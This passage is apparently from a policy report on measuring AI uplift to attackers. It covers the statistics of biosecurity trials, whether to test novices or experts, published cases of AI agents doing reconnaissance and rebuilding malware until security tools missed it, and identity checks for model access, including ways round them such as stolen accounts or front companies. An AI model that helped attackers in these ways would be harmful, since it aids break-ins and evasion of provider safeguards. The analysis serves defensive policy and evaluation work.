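Researchers therefore can't yet tell whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate real effects overall, and Righetti agrees. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

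Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by changing one condition at a time. One trial might give half of its AI users several weeks of practice with the models, and another might let half of its volunteers continue for six months. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying such conditions to find the circumstances in which people with AI become dangerous.

### What "no significant difference" rules out

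A small trial can miss an important effect even for people exactly like its volunteers. Hong and colleagues assumed that AI would raise completion of the core tasks from 18.8% to 40.4%, and they planned for a 90% chance of detecting an effect that large (90% statistical power). Only 6.6% of the control group completed the tasks, and with so few successes the trial had much less power than planned.

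For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the usual approximation is:

power ≈ Φ[(*d* − 1.645 × *s*₀) ÷ *s*₁]

Here *d* is the true difference between the success rates, *s*₀ is the standard error if AI has no effect, *s*₁ is the standard error if the difference is *d*, and Φ converts the expression in brackets into a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 6.6% to 20%, with 77 people in each group. Then *d* is 13.4 percentage points, *s*₀ is about 5.5 and *s*₁ is about 5.4. The expression in brackets is 0.82, which gives a power of 79%.

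The approximation is unreliable when successes are this rare, so Hong and colleagues switched to an exact test before they knew who was in which group. The exact test is more cautious and detects real effects less often:

| True success rate with AI | Gain over 6.6% | Power, approximation | Power, exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4% (1.42 times the baseline) | 2.8 points | 16% | About 9% |
| 16.6% | 10 points | 62% | About 53% |
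| 20% | 13.4 points | 79% | About 74% |
| 27% (the forecasters' median) | 20.4 points | 96% | About 95% |

The trial was very likely to detect an effect as large as forecasters expected, but had only about an even chance of detecting a ten-point gain. Hong and colleagues give a somewhat higher estimate, a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which means a rise to about 17%. On either estimate, the trial could easily have missed a gain that would worry a biosecurity official.

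Once the results are in, the confidence interval is more informative than the statistical power. The 95% interval for AI's effect on completing the core tasks runs from a decrease of roughly 10 percentage points to an increase of 7. For these volunteers and models, a rise to 20% is therefore unlikely, but a rise of five points, or 50 more successes per 1,000 people who try, is still possible.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. If two more AI users had finished, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate, at 7.8%.

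Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers should stop treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would be tolerable and then test whether the true effect is smaller. The Active Site result would pass with a limit of ten points but narrowly fail with a limit of five. These figures only illustrate how much the outcome depends on the limit, since choosing it afterwards would defeat the purpose of the test.

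Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials to have at least 95% power, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. At that power and with the same baseline, a trial would need about 220 people per group to detect a ten-point gain and about 440 to detect a doubling. By contrast, the Amazon and Nemesys study counted an effect as material only if it passed a strict correction for multiple tests, was large enough, and appeared both when volunteers wrote plans from scratch and when they revised existing ones. Those rules reduce false alarms but make it easier to miss real uplift.

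### Whether to test novices or experts

A larger trial of novices would still reveal little about trained people. Critics of novice trials point out that serious attackers have often had training. A virologist led Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, and the FBI attributed the American anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior researcher at a government biodefence laboratory. Critics also expect better models to help experts first, because experts know what to ask and can spot wrong answers. If so, a developer that waits for novices to succeed will recognise the danger too late. But the evidence on who benefits first is mixed, and the order may differ between biology and hacking.

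Defenders of novice trials reply that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a biological attack if they thought they could succeed. A country of 300 million people would have about 300 potential attackers, but only 0.2 among its 200,000 people with biology doctorates. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely as a novice to succeed for the two groups to pose the same risk. The success rates in the earlier example (10% per step for weak attackers and 80% for strong ones) exceed that threshold, since they make a strong attacker 4,096 times as likely to complete four steps. The calculation also assumes that experts act alone, whereas Aum's leaders recruited experts.

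*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* gives other reasons for testing people with a little training. Volunteers for its biological scenario needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a degree in the subject. The paper excludes complete beginners on the grounds that they couldn't act on a model's advice. It gives two reasons for excluding more skilled people: their existing ability would inflate the measured effect, and safety policies are concerned with whether a model enables people who were not already a threat.

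The claim that expert participants inflate the results is wrong for a properly controlled trial, because the control group has similar expertise. The argument from policy is stronger, but it applies only to policies about novices. For example, a trial with college students can't show whether a model has reached Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which is about replacing world-leading specialists.

Righetti thinks expert trials are essential but substantially harder to run than novice trials. Teams of experts are more difficult to recruit, and success is much harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. The work could also be dangerous and would need closer oversight. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such trials now, since the methods will take several attempts to get right.

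Experts also vary more than novices, which makes a small trial less precise. One solution is a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with AI and a comparable task without it, and half of them start with AI. Each person then serves as their own control. If ρ is the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks, then for the same precision:

people needed in a crossover trial = (1 − ρ) ÷ 2 × people needed in a trial with separate groups

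If each expert does one task with AI and another without it, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.6, 20 experts would provide as much information as 100 split into two equal groups. However, the tasks have to be equally difficult, and experts who start with AI may learn something that helps them when they later work without it.

In the Amazon and Nemesys study, one group wrote plans without AI on the first day and revised them with AI on the second. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so any improvement could have come partly from the extra four hours of work.

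Most of this debate overlooks people between the two extremes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) raises the possibility that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill the gaps in their knowledge. Both the Active Site trial and the Amazon and Nemesys study excluded these experts. They would be a sensible group to test next because they already have laboratory skills, and researchers could measure their success on established procedures outside their speciality.

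### Ethics and secrecy

The most realistic trial would have volunteers practise a real attack for months under strong incentives. No responsible ethics board would approve that, so some differences between trials and real attempts will remain no matter how much funding researchers have.

The safety and ethics precautions in Active Site's trial made it less like a real attempt to make a biological weapon. Volunteers gave informed consent, took safety training and could withdraw without losing pay for the time they had worked. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the study. Hong and colleagues kept the harmless tasks biologically separate so that nobody who completed them all would have made part of a weapon. The virus that volunteers produced can't replicate on its own and is generally considered simpler to make than influenza.

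Volunteers can consent to risks to themselves, but not on behalf of people they might later harm with their new skills. In this trial that risk was probably very small, since universities routinely teach the same techniques. It would be much larger if researchers brought experts together to design new weapons, even on paper. Studies that collect written attack plans have a similar problem, because the plans could help an attacker if they leaked.

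Publishing the methods can also be risky. Hong and colleagues asked an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security to assess the dangers. After the board authorised publication, the researchers released their statistical plan and code, which let others check the analysis. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over the design, but a board without funders' representatives would have been a better judge of what to publish.

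Much of the other evidence is less open. Paskov and colleagues report that the researchers behind three of the 16 trials didn't expect to publish, for security or commercial reasons. One interviewee complained that companies' reports often leave unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned an attack. Secrecy only partly explains these missing details. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 studies of human performance used to evaluate AI models and found that the methods generally lacked rigour and documentation.

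Paskov and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving vetted reviewers the full methods. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes keep a secure register where researchers would submit their plans for independent review before collecting data. Under either system, the public version could describe the volunteers' training, the time they had, the tools available to the control group and the number who succeeded in each group. Readers need these details to judge a result, and the details would be almost useless to an attacker.

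## What reports of real AI misuse show about attackers' skill

Reports of real misuse describe actual attackers, rather than study volunteers who may not resemble them. AI companies investigate accounts that break their rules and publish some of the cases. Security agencies combine such reports with intelligence and evidence from victims. But investigators cannot rerun an attack without AI to see what difference the model made, and they usually have to guess the attacker's own ability. The most detailed cases concern hacking.

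### How investigators judge skill

An AI company can read an attacker's requests, the model's answers, the resulting code and often the commands an AI agent ran. Someone who corrects the model's mistakes probably knows more than someone who pastes in one error message after another. Investigators can also consider which targets the attacker chose, how the attack went and any careless mistakes the attacker made.

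Clues about an attacker's skill can conflict. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking criminal who ran ten rented servers that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys left in the code. The same person exposed the address of one of the servers and left login details in files that others could find. These look like a careless amateur's mistakes, although the system itself looks like the work of a capable engineer. The AI model may have done most of that engineering.

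A person's background is better evidence of skill, because AI can't supply it. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group in Hunan as computing undergraduates. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Their group targeted about fifty organisations and had agents searching around the clock for unknown weaknesses in security products. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible discoveries in a month. Magic's safety policy describes a hypothetical attacker at about the level of these two students, though the students also had colleagues and shared tools.

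Investigators rarely know this much about a person. Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, since a lone amateur's tools can now look like a government's. This also makes it harder to show that an attacker is unskilled, because polished malware could have come from an expert or from a beginner with a good model. Stolen accounts add to the confusion because the attacker's activity appears under the legitimate customer's name.

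### Three operations from 2026

Anthropic disrupted the following three operations between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos. Anthropic was the main assessor of each case, and it chose these cases because they were unusually notable.

The first attacker, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone, targeted European political parties, media outlets, think-tanks and their software suppliers in spring 2026. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker broke into at least 14. The stolen data included an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, some of them listing party donors and members. With Claude's help, the attacker developed an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in common website software, which worked on at least four sites. AI agents did much of the reconnaissance and checked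 each other's findings. The attacker also built a search engine for people linked to a political movement and loaded it with tens of millions of rows of stolen personal data.

Anthropic presents this as a case of AI turning low-level hacktivists into the equivalent of "advanced persistent threats", organised groups that can stay inside a target for a long time. The evidence that this person started at a low level is weak. The attacker hid among the traffic of legitimate customers and tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back. Either the person already knew these tricks or the model supplied them, and a motivated amateur and a fairly experienced programmer could have left much the same record. The case is stronger evidence that AI reduces the number of people an attack needs, because one person did what Anthropic thinks would previously have taken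 a team.

The organised criminals were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. They already knew which data would sell, had channels for selling it and had practice at extortion. AI let them work faster and in unfamiliar systems. Operators often set a general goal without understanding the victim's network, and let the model examine the network, write the necessary programs and keep trying. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

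Anthropic reports these thefts as confirmed, along with the theft of more than a terabyte from a technology company. It is more cautious about the group's other claims, such as being able to control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Criminals have an obvious reason to exaggerate to a victim they are extorting, so such a claim is weak evidence of their skill.

The state-backed case is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to the group known as Midnight Blizzard. Its targets included Ukrainian officials, European governments and drone manufacturers. Such groups wrote their own malware long before chatbots existed, and replaced it whenever defenders learned to recognise it. In this operation, AI agents checked whether security products had detected the malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. The human operators mainly adjusted the automated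 workflows and chose the targets. They stole email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. In July 2026, Microsoft separately described one of the methods, an attack on hotel guests through the hotels' wireless networks. That supports Anthropic's account of the break-ins, but it doesn't establish how much of the work AI did.

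Anthropic concludes that intent has replaced sophistication as the main difference between state-backed groups and criminals. The cases can't establish this, because Anthropic picked the most notable operations of each kind, and those could look equally sophisticated even if typical operations differ. The case studies would also leave out low-skilled users who tried something similar and failed.

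Even some of the published operations failed at the attacker's main goal. A Russian-speaking criminal with a history of breaking into hotel-booking and financial platforms attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but more than a dozen different attempts to get it failed. The case also offers a rare comparison of one attacker's work over time, though a limited one, because the targets changed along with the methods and the earlier break-ins may also have involved AI.

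### Did AI let less-skilled attackers do more?

A larger set of accounts gives better evidence than a few striking cases. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage.

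The score adds these components. Multiplying them would give zero to someone who had built working malware but not yet used it, and Guru and colleagues wanted such people to stand out. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is, not whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues report that more low- and mid-skilled attackers were using models in live operations, having previously used them mostly for preparation. They conclude that attackers were moving towards riskier work without becoming more skilled. The law firm Mishcon de Reya went a little further in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), describing opportunistic attackers operating at the level of far more capable ones.

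Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. In principle, it could explain the whole rise. Suppose each half of the year had 1,000 risky accounts and 2,000 less risky ones, and the company at first caught 10% of each group. Risky accounts would make up 100 of the 300 it caught, or 33%. If it then learned to catch 25% of the risky accounts and still caught 10% of the others, the risky share would rise to 250 of 450, or 56%, although the attackers had not changed. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

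Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between technical sophistication and the rest of the risk score, which means skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques an attacker used was about as weak a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. According to ITPro, the least skilled accounts used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

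If AI were making up for missing skill, we would expect a weak correlation, but other factors could also produce one. The skill ratings may be inaccurate, and random errors in them would weaken the correlation. The selection of accounts could also weaken it, because all 832 were included for activity that was serious enough for a ban and left enough detail to classify. If beginners have to do something especially alarming to attract attention, those in the sample will look about as dangerous as the experts, even if most beginners are harmless.

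The number of techniques also tends to overstate ability, since an attacker can ask a model for help with a technique and still fail to use it successfully. Guru and colleagues suggest that five years earlier, using 16 techniques might have indicated a mature, well-resourced operation, but they have no comparable sample from that time.

Their clearest marker of a high-risk attacker was lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network. Only 54 accounts used AI for it, and they scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of this gap may exist because the scoring gives such activities extra weight.

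The study shows that some people whom Anthropic rated as low-skilled were using AI inside victims' networks, but not how many of them would have failed without it. RAND's trial, which had a control group, found that AI helped novices on the easiest attack chain, so the claim is plausible. But the two studies measured different things, and the size of the effect among real attackers is still unknown.

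Another problem, which Mishcon de Reya points out, is that Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models, and more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched. If so, the most skilled people in the sample are not the most skilled attackers in the world, and may be those who were careless or thought a better model was worth the risk. Historical records of terrorism have a similar gap, though they mostly lack the failures.

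### Official gradings by type of attacker

Government agencies see incidents that AI companies don't. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% had links to states. These figures come from RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a summary of a lecture by the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne.

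The NCSC bases its assessments on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. Its January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, graded how much AI would help three types of attacker over the following two years. The grades, from lowest to highest, were minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

| Part of the attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised criminals | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
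|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, other deception and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Removing stolen data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

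In the NCSC's grades, who gains most depends on the stage of the attack. Less-skilled attackers had the larger expected gains early in an attack, but none in lateral movement, where the NCSC thought human expertise would still be necessary. Their gains were "from a low base", so even a large improvement could leave them well behind an organised gang. The grades have no numbers attached, and outsiders can't inspect the classified evidence behind them.

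In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), the NCSC still expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. It thought skilled criminals would offer AI tools as a service, which would help novices with opportunistic attacks. It also judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and said skilled people would have to stay involved.

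Several of Anthropic's cases cast some doubt on that last judgement. In them, agents carried out reconnaissance, break-ins and theft for hours or days with little supervision. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results, so the attacks were not automated from end to end. But choosing a target doesn't require the technical skill that the NCSC had in mind.

The agency's more recent statements emphasise scale more. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, describes AI as unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient. The latest full assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, came out in November 2026 and looks ahead to 2028. In his June lecture, Horne had already predicted that by 2028 attackers would probably use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology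 across critical infrastructure on a large scale. Exploiting a known weakness generally takes less expertise than discovering a new one, so this forecast could apply to a wide range of attackers.

The effect is hard to see in national figures so far. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software companies were finding and fixing far more weaknesses, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. Mishcon de Reya cites Verizon data in which such attacks started 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Because that figure is a share of breaches, it doesn't show whether the number of attacks rose, and it includes attackers who used no AI.

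Any grading of this kind now goes out of date quickly. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated within months (*Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*, Canadian Centre for Cyber Security). So a two-year forecast for each type of attacker may be wrong for most of the period it covers.

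### When an agent does most of the work

The earlier attack-chain model gives a rough idea of how much less an operator's ability matters when an agent does part of the work. If weak and strong attackers again have a 10% and an 80% chance of completing each step, and the agent does its own steps equally well for both, then:

strong attacker's advantage = (80% ÷ 10%)^(number of steps the person still has to do)

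In a six-step attack without AI, the strong attacker is about 262,000 times as likely to succeed as the weak one. If the AI agent does four of the steps, the advantage falls to 64 times. If it does five, the advantage is eight times, and it disappears only if the agent does all six. Skill can therefore lose most of its predictive value and still matter a lot, as long as the person has to do one difficult step.

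How much agents can take over depends partly on how long they can work without going wrong. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, METR reported that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the figure was about an hour. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that rate they would reach a working month (about 160 hours) about nine months later.

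An agent that can do more than three working days of skilled work could handle large parts of the break-ins described above, several of which took only hours. But METR's tasks are mostly software problems, and a 50% success rate is poor for an attacker who gets only one chance. The same rate is much more useful to someone who can attack hundreds of organisations and doesn't care which attacks succeed. Better agents should therefore help opportunistic criminals sooner than they help spies who need to get into one particular ministry.

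A different kind of skill may replace the old one. Guru and colleagues gave their maximum score of 100 to a suspected state-sponsored group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. It stood out because its members had connected Claude to a set of hacking tools and built software that let the model move from one stage of an attack to the next by itself. Guru and colleagues call this orchestration and expect it to distinguish the most dangerous attackers.

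In Zhang's matrix, orchestration is a skill with AI, separate from knowledge of hacking, so a profile that grades only hacking knowledge would miss it. The advantage of being able to build orchestration software may not last. Anthropic found that free, publicly available frameworks already reproduce much of it, and several of the attackers in its 2026 cases used them. Once anyone can download this software, having built it is a weak indicator of who is dangerous.

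Some limits on attackers have little to do with software. Anthropic found that people still chose the targets and decided what to do with the results. The Russian operators needed to know which officials and drone suppliers mattered to their government, and the criminals needed to know what victims would pay to keep secret. Anthropic also found that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. It's unclear how much of this human involvement was necessary. A model could suggest targets, and attackers may keep that choice simply because they care about it.

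Attackers have to pay for computing, although the French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on other people's stolen accounts. Criminals also have to turn stolen data into cash, which requires buyers or victims frightened enough to pay, and a way to receive the money anonymously.

Influence operations, which try to sway public opinion by deception, have a similar bottleneck. AI makes the writing easier, but operators still need a way to reach an audience. One French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and almost nobody seems to have paid attention. Among the campaigns Anthropic found, those that reached the most people had state broadcasters to distribute their material.

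Physical work is still a barrier to attacks that need hardware. Anthropic also investigated four attempts to develop conventional weapons, including a guided rocket that a group in northern Yemen tested in the field. In all four, the people involved already had the relevant expertise and access to the equipment, and they used Claude to write and improve the software. These cases are much clearer examples than the hacking cases of AI helping people who are already capable.

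Attackers also have to avoid arrest for as long as they keep operating. An agent can help disguise an attack, but it can't undo a mistake its operator made years ago, such as reusing a nickname. Using a commercial model adds another risk because the company may have a record of every step. An attacker can avoid that by running an open model on private machines, but then has to set it up, pay for the hardware and usually accept a weaker model.

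## Checking individual users: methods, error rates and fairness

A company that keeps records of its users' activity can also check who they are before giving them access to its most capable models. Providers look at a person's identity, employer, qualifications and stated purpose, and later at how they use the model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift at OpenAI from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. These checks can establish fairly reliably who someone is and what they can do, but they are much weaker evidence of what they intend.

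### Access to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and reserves Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, for users it has checked. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, users must apply for Mythos through a verification programme for either cybersecurity or the life sciences. Approval for cybersecurity relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards and leaves those for biology in place.

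Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access. The middle tier is for red teams, which attack computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming weaknesses | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
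| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Most users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Evidence | Identity, description of the work | Also proof of a real testing operation | Also authority to test such systems |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Applicants show a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

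Red Team Access usually requires evidence of skill as well. A company's own red team can offer certifications, published research or a redacted report of an earlier test. A small testing firm without formal accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, so a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

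Checks continue after approval. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which makes some models less likely to refuse defensive work such as analysing malware. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which covers advanced, authorised testing. OpenAI relaxes GPT-6.2 Astra's standard safeguards only for Red users. Access to a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval.

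OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, its security skills and their planned work. It weighs their identity, the risks, the intended use and their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether an applicant meets the last criterion. That criterion fits poorly with OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), in which the company promised clear, objective criteria and said it did not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

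OpenAI's biology programmes are for organisations. *Trusted access for biology research* says that asking about an applicant's organisation and plans helps the company identify people with no legitimate scientific need. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is narrower. It is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement, and they request an application through their account representative. The models these institutions can use give fuller answers on sensitive topics but still refuse to help with weapons.

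### Competence, legitimacy and intent

The checks in these schemes provide evidence about different things:

| Check | Competence | Legitimacy | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and selfie | None | Confirms who the person is | Very little, though a named user has more to fear from the police |
| Business registration | None | Confirms that the organisation exists | Very little |
| Certifications, research, past reports | Strong | Some | Very little |
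| Confirmation that the owner has authorised each test | None | Strong, if true | Some |
| Description of planned work | Some | Some | Weak, because the applicant writes it |
| Background check | None | Some | Some, from past conduct |
| Pattern of use | Strong | Some | Probably the best available, but only after access begins |

An organisation seeking Red Team Access states that it has background checks in place. Anthropic doesn't run them itself, so their quality depends on the organisation. Anthropic also bans any request with stated malicious intent, but this misses people who don't disclose their intent.

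These checks stop poorly resourced attackers much more easily than well-resourced ones. A teenager with a stolen credit card would struggle to produce two certified testers and a client reference, but a state intelligence service could set up a genuine testing firm, hire qualified staff and wait a year until the registration was old enough. In terms of Zhang's matrix, the requirements mostly test an attacker's money, organisation and time.

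Some real attackers would also look much like legitimate applicants. For example, the career record of the Hunan student with the security internship would not distinguish that student from thousands of others entering the field.

An attacker can avoid the checks by taking over an approved account, as the French-speaking hacktivist did with ordinary accounts. Anthropic therefore sets security rules for approved customers. From 15 December 2026, even customers in the lowest tier must use a phishing-resistant login method and may not use long-lived access keys.

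### The trained insider

Providers treat proof of expertise as a reason to grant access, but trained people are also the most capable of causing harm. In the opening example, the biologist gained more percentage points from AI than the beginner, yet a credential check would give access only to the biologist.

Credentials are better evidence that giving someone access will be useful than that it will be safe. The usual argument for admitting qualified people is still a good one, because they do the work these models are meant for and almost none of them want to hurt anyone.

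Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have faced this problem for much longer. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from.

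If the FBI was right that Ivins carried out the anthrax attacks, the attacker had passed every check on competence and legitimacy. After the attacks, Congress required the FBI to screen everyone with access to the most dangerous pathogens. The FBI looks for things like serious criminal convictions, links to terrorism and past commitment to a mental institution. Ivins kept working with anthrax for years after the screening began.

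Official reviewers later disagreed about how useful extra vetting would be. A panel of mainly psychiatric experts examined Ivins's medical records and concluded that his history should have disqualified him and that the Army could have found it by following up. The panel was judging in hindsight, and many people with a similar history never harm anyone. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, had recommended against a national reliability programme for laboratory staff in 2009. It found little evidence that such programmes could predict who would become a threat.

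The government nevertheless added requirements in 2012 for the pathogens it considers most dangerous. Laboratories must now assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards, partly through reports from colleagues. An AI provider's monitoring of use is similar, except that the provider mostly sees prompts rather than the mood and behaviour that colleagues see.

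### What a 99% accurate test would find

The advisory board's doubts make sense because attackers are so rare. Righetti estimates from past cases and expert judgement that about 0.03 per million science and engineering (STEM) graduates would try to make a dangerous virus in a given year, or 0.6 people a year among 20 million graduates.

Suppose a test flags 99% of would-be attackers and correctly clears 99% of everyone else. It would wrongly flag 1% of 20 million people, or about 200,000. The share of flags that are correct is:

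(0.99 × 0.6) ÷ (0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 20,000,000) ≈ 0.000003

Only about three flags in a million would be correct. An investigator who reviewed all 200,000 flags each year would find a would-be attacker about once every 20 months, assuming they could recognise one.

Changing the population or the evidence changes the result:

| What the provider does | Innocent people flagged each year | Would-be attackers flagged each year | Share of flags that are correct |
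|---|---|---|---|
| Tests 20 million STEM graduates | 200,000 | 0.59 | 0.0003% |
| Tests only 150,000 people with laboratory biology doctorates | 1,500 | 0.045 | 0.003% |
| Requires two independent tests to flag the same STEM graduate | 2,000 | 0.59 | 0.03% |
| Requires four independent tests to flag the same STEM graduate | 0.2 | 0.58 | 74% |

The row for doctorates uses Righetti's estimate that these biologists are ten times as likely as STEM graduates to make an attempt in a given year. Testing only them makes each flag ten times as likely to be correct, but almost every flag is still wrong.

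A narrower test also misses everyone outside the group. On Righetti's figures, which include another 200 million people with other backgrounds, biologists with doctorates would make less than 2% of all attempts. But about 20% of them could make a virus unaided, compared with 1% of STEM graduates and 0.1% of the others. Multiplying these shares by the attempt rates, and ignoring arrests, gives the biologists about half of the attempts by people with this skill.

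That advantage shrinks as AI gets better at helping people with little training. In Righetti's scenario of a future model that can help with both the laboratory work and planning an attack, the shares of the three groups able to make a virus rise to 40%, 11% and 1%, and attempts by the two less-trained groups double. The biologists then account for only about a tenth of the capable attempts, so a provider gets less protection from checking specialists alone.

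In principle, combining four independent tests, each 99% accurate, would make a flag more likely right than wrong. But real checks are rarely independent. Someone who has invented an employer will also have invented a matching purpose, and a nervous but innocent person may look odd in several ways.

The 99% figure is also hypothetical. Measuring how often a test catches attackers would require a large group of known attackers, and at these rates there are far too few. But providers can measure how often they refuse legitimate people, either by re-examining a random sample of refusals in depth or by counting how many refused applicants later succeed with better documents. They could then publish the results.

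### What should happen to a person the test flags

A test with so many false alarms can still be worthwhile if a flag has only mild consequences. In Righetti's scenario, STEM graduates would make 1.2 attempts a year, and access to the model would raise each person's chance of being able to make a virus by ten percentage points. If a flag reliably kept people away from the model, the test would prevent about 0.12 capable attempts a year. If each false alarm cost an innocent person $100 in lost time, the total would be $20 million a year, or about $170 million for each capable attempt prevented. Righetti thinks such an attack, if nobody stopped it, would have about a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, with perhaps 2.5 million deaths, so the test looks well worth the cost.

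But with a possible death toll that high, the same arithmetic could seem to justify ruining the careers of 200,000 innocent people. Providers should therefore decide what they are willing to do to an innocent person before they calculate anything. When 99.9997% of flags are wrong, asking for another document or temporarily switching someone to a weaker model may be acceptable, but cutting off all access or calling the police requires specific evidence about that person.

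Access programmes avoid some of these false alarms by requiring applicants to give a reason for access, without treating anyone outside the programme as a suspect. If a provider admitted all 150,000 biologists with doctorates, Righetti's rate implies about one would-be attacker every 22 years. The actual number could be higher because people planning an attack have a stronger reason to apply. Checking that applicants are the biologists they say they are is therefore very useful, even though it can't detect a malicious biologist.

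### Preventing misuse and preserving use

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which a restriction may reduce legitimate use more than it reduces misuse. They think restrictions on capabilities are justified when other measures aren't enough, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to intervene.

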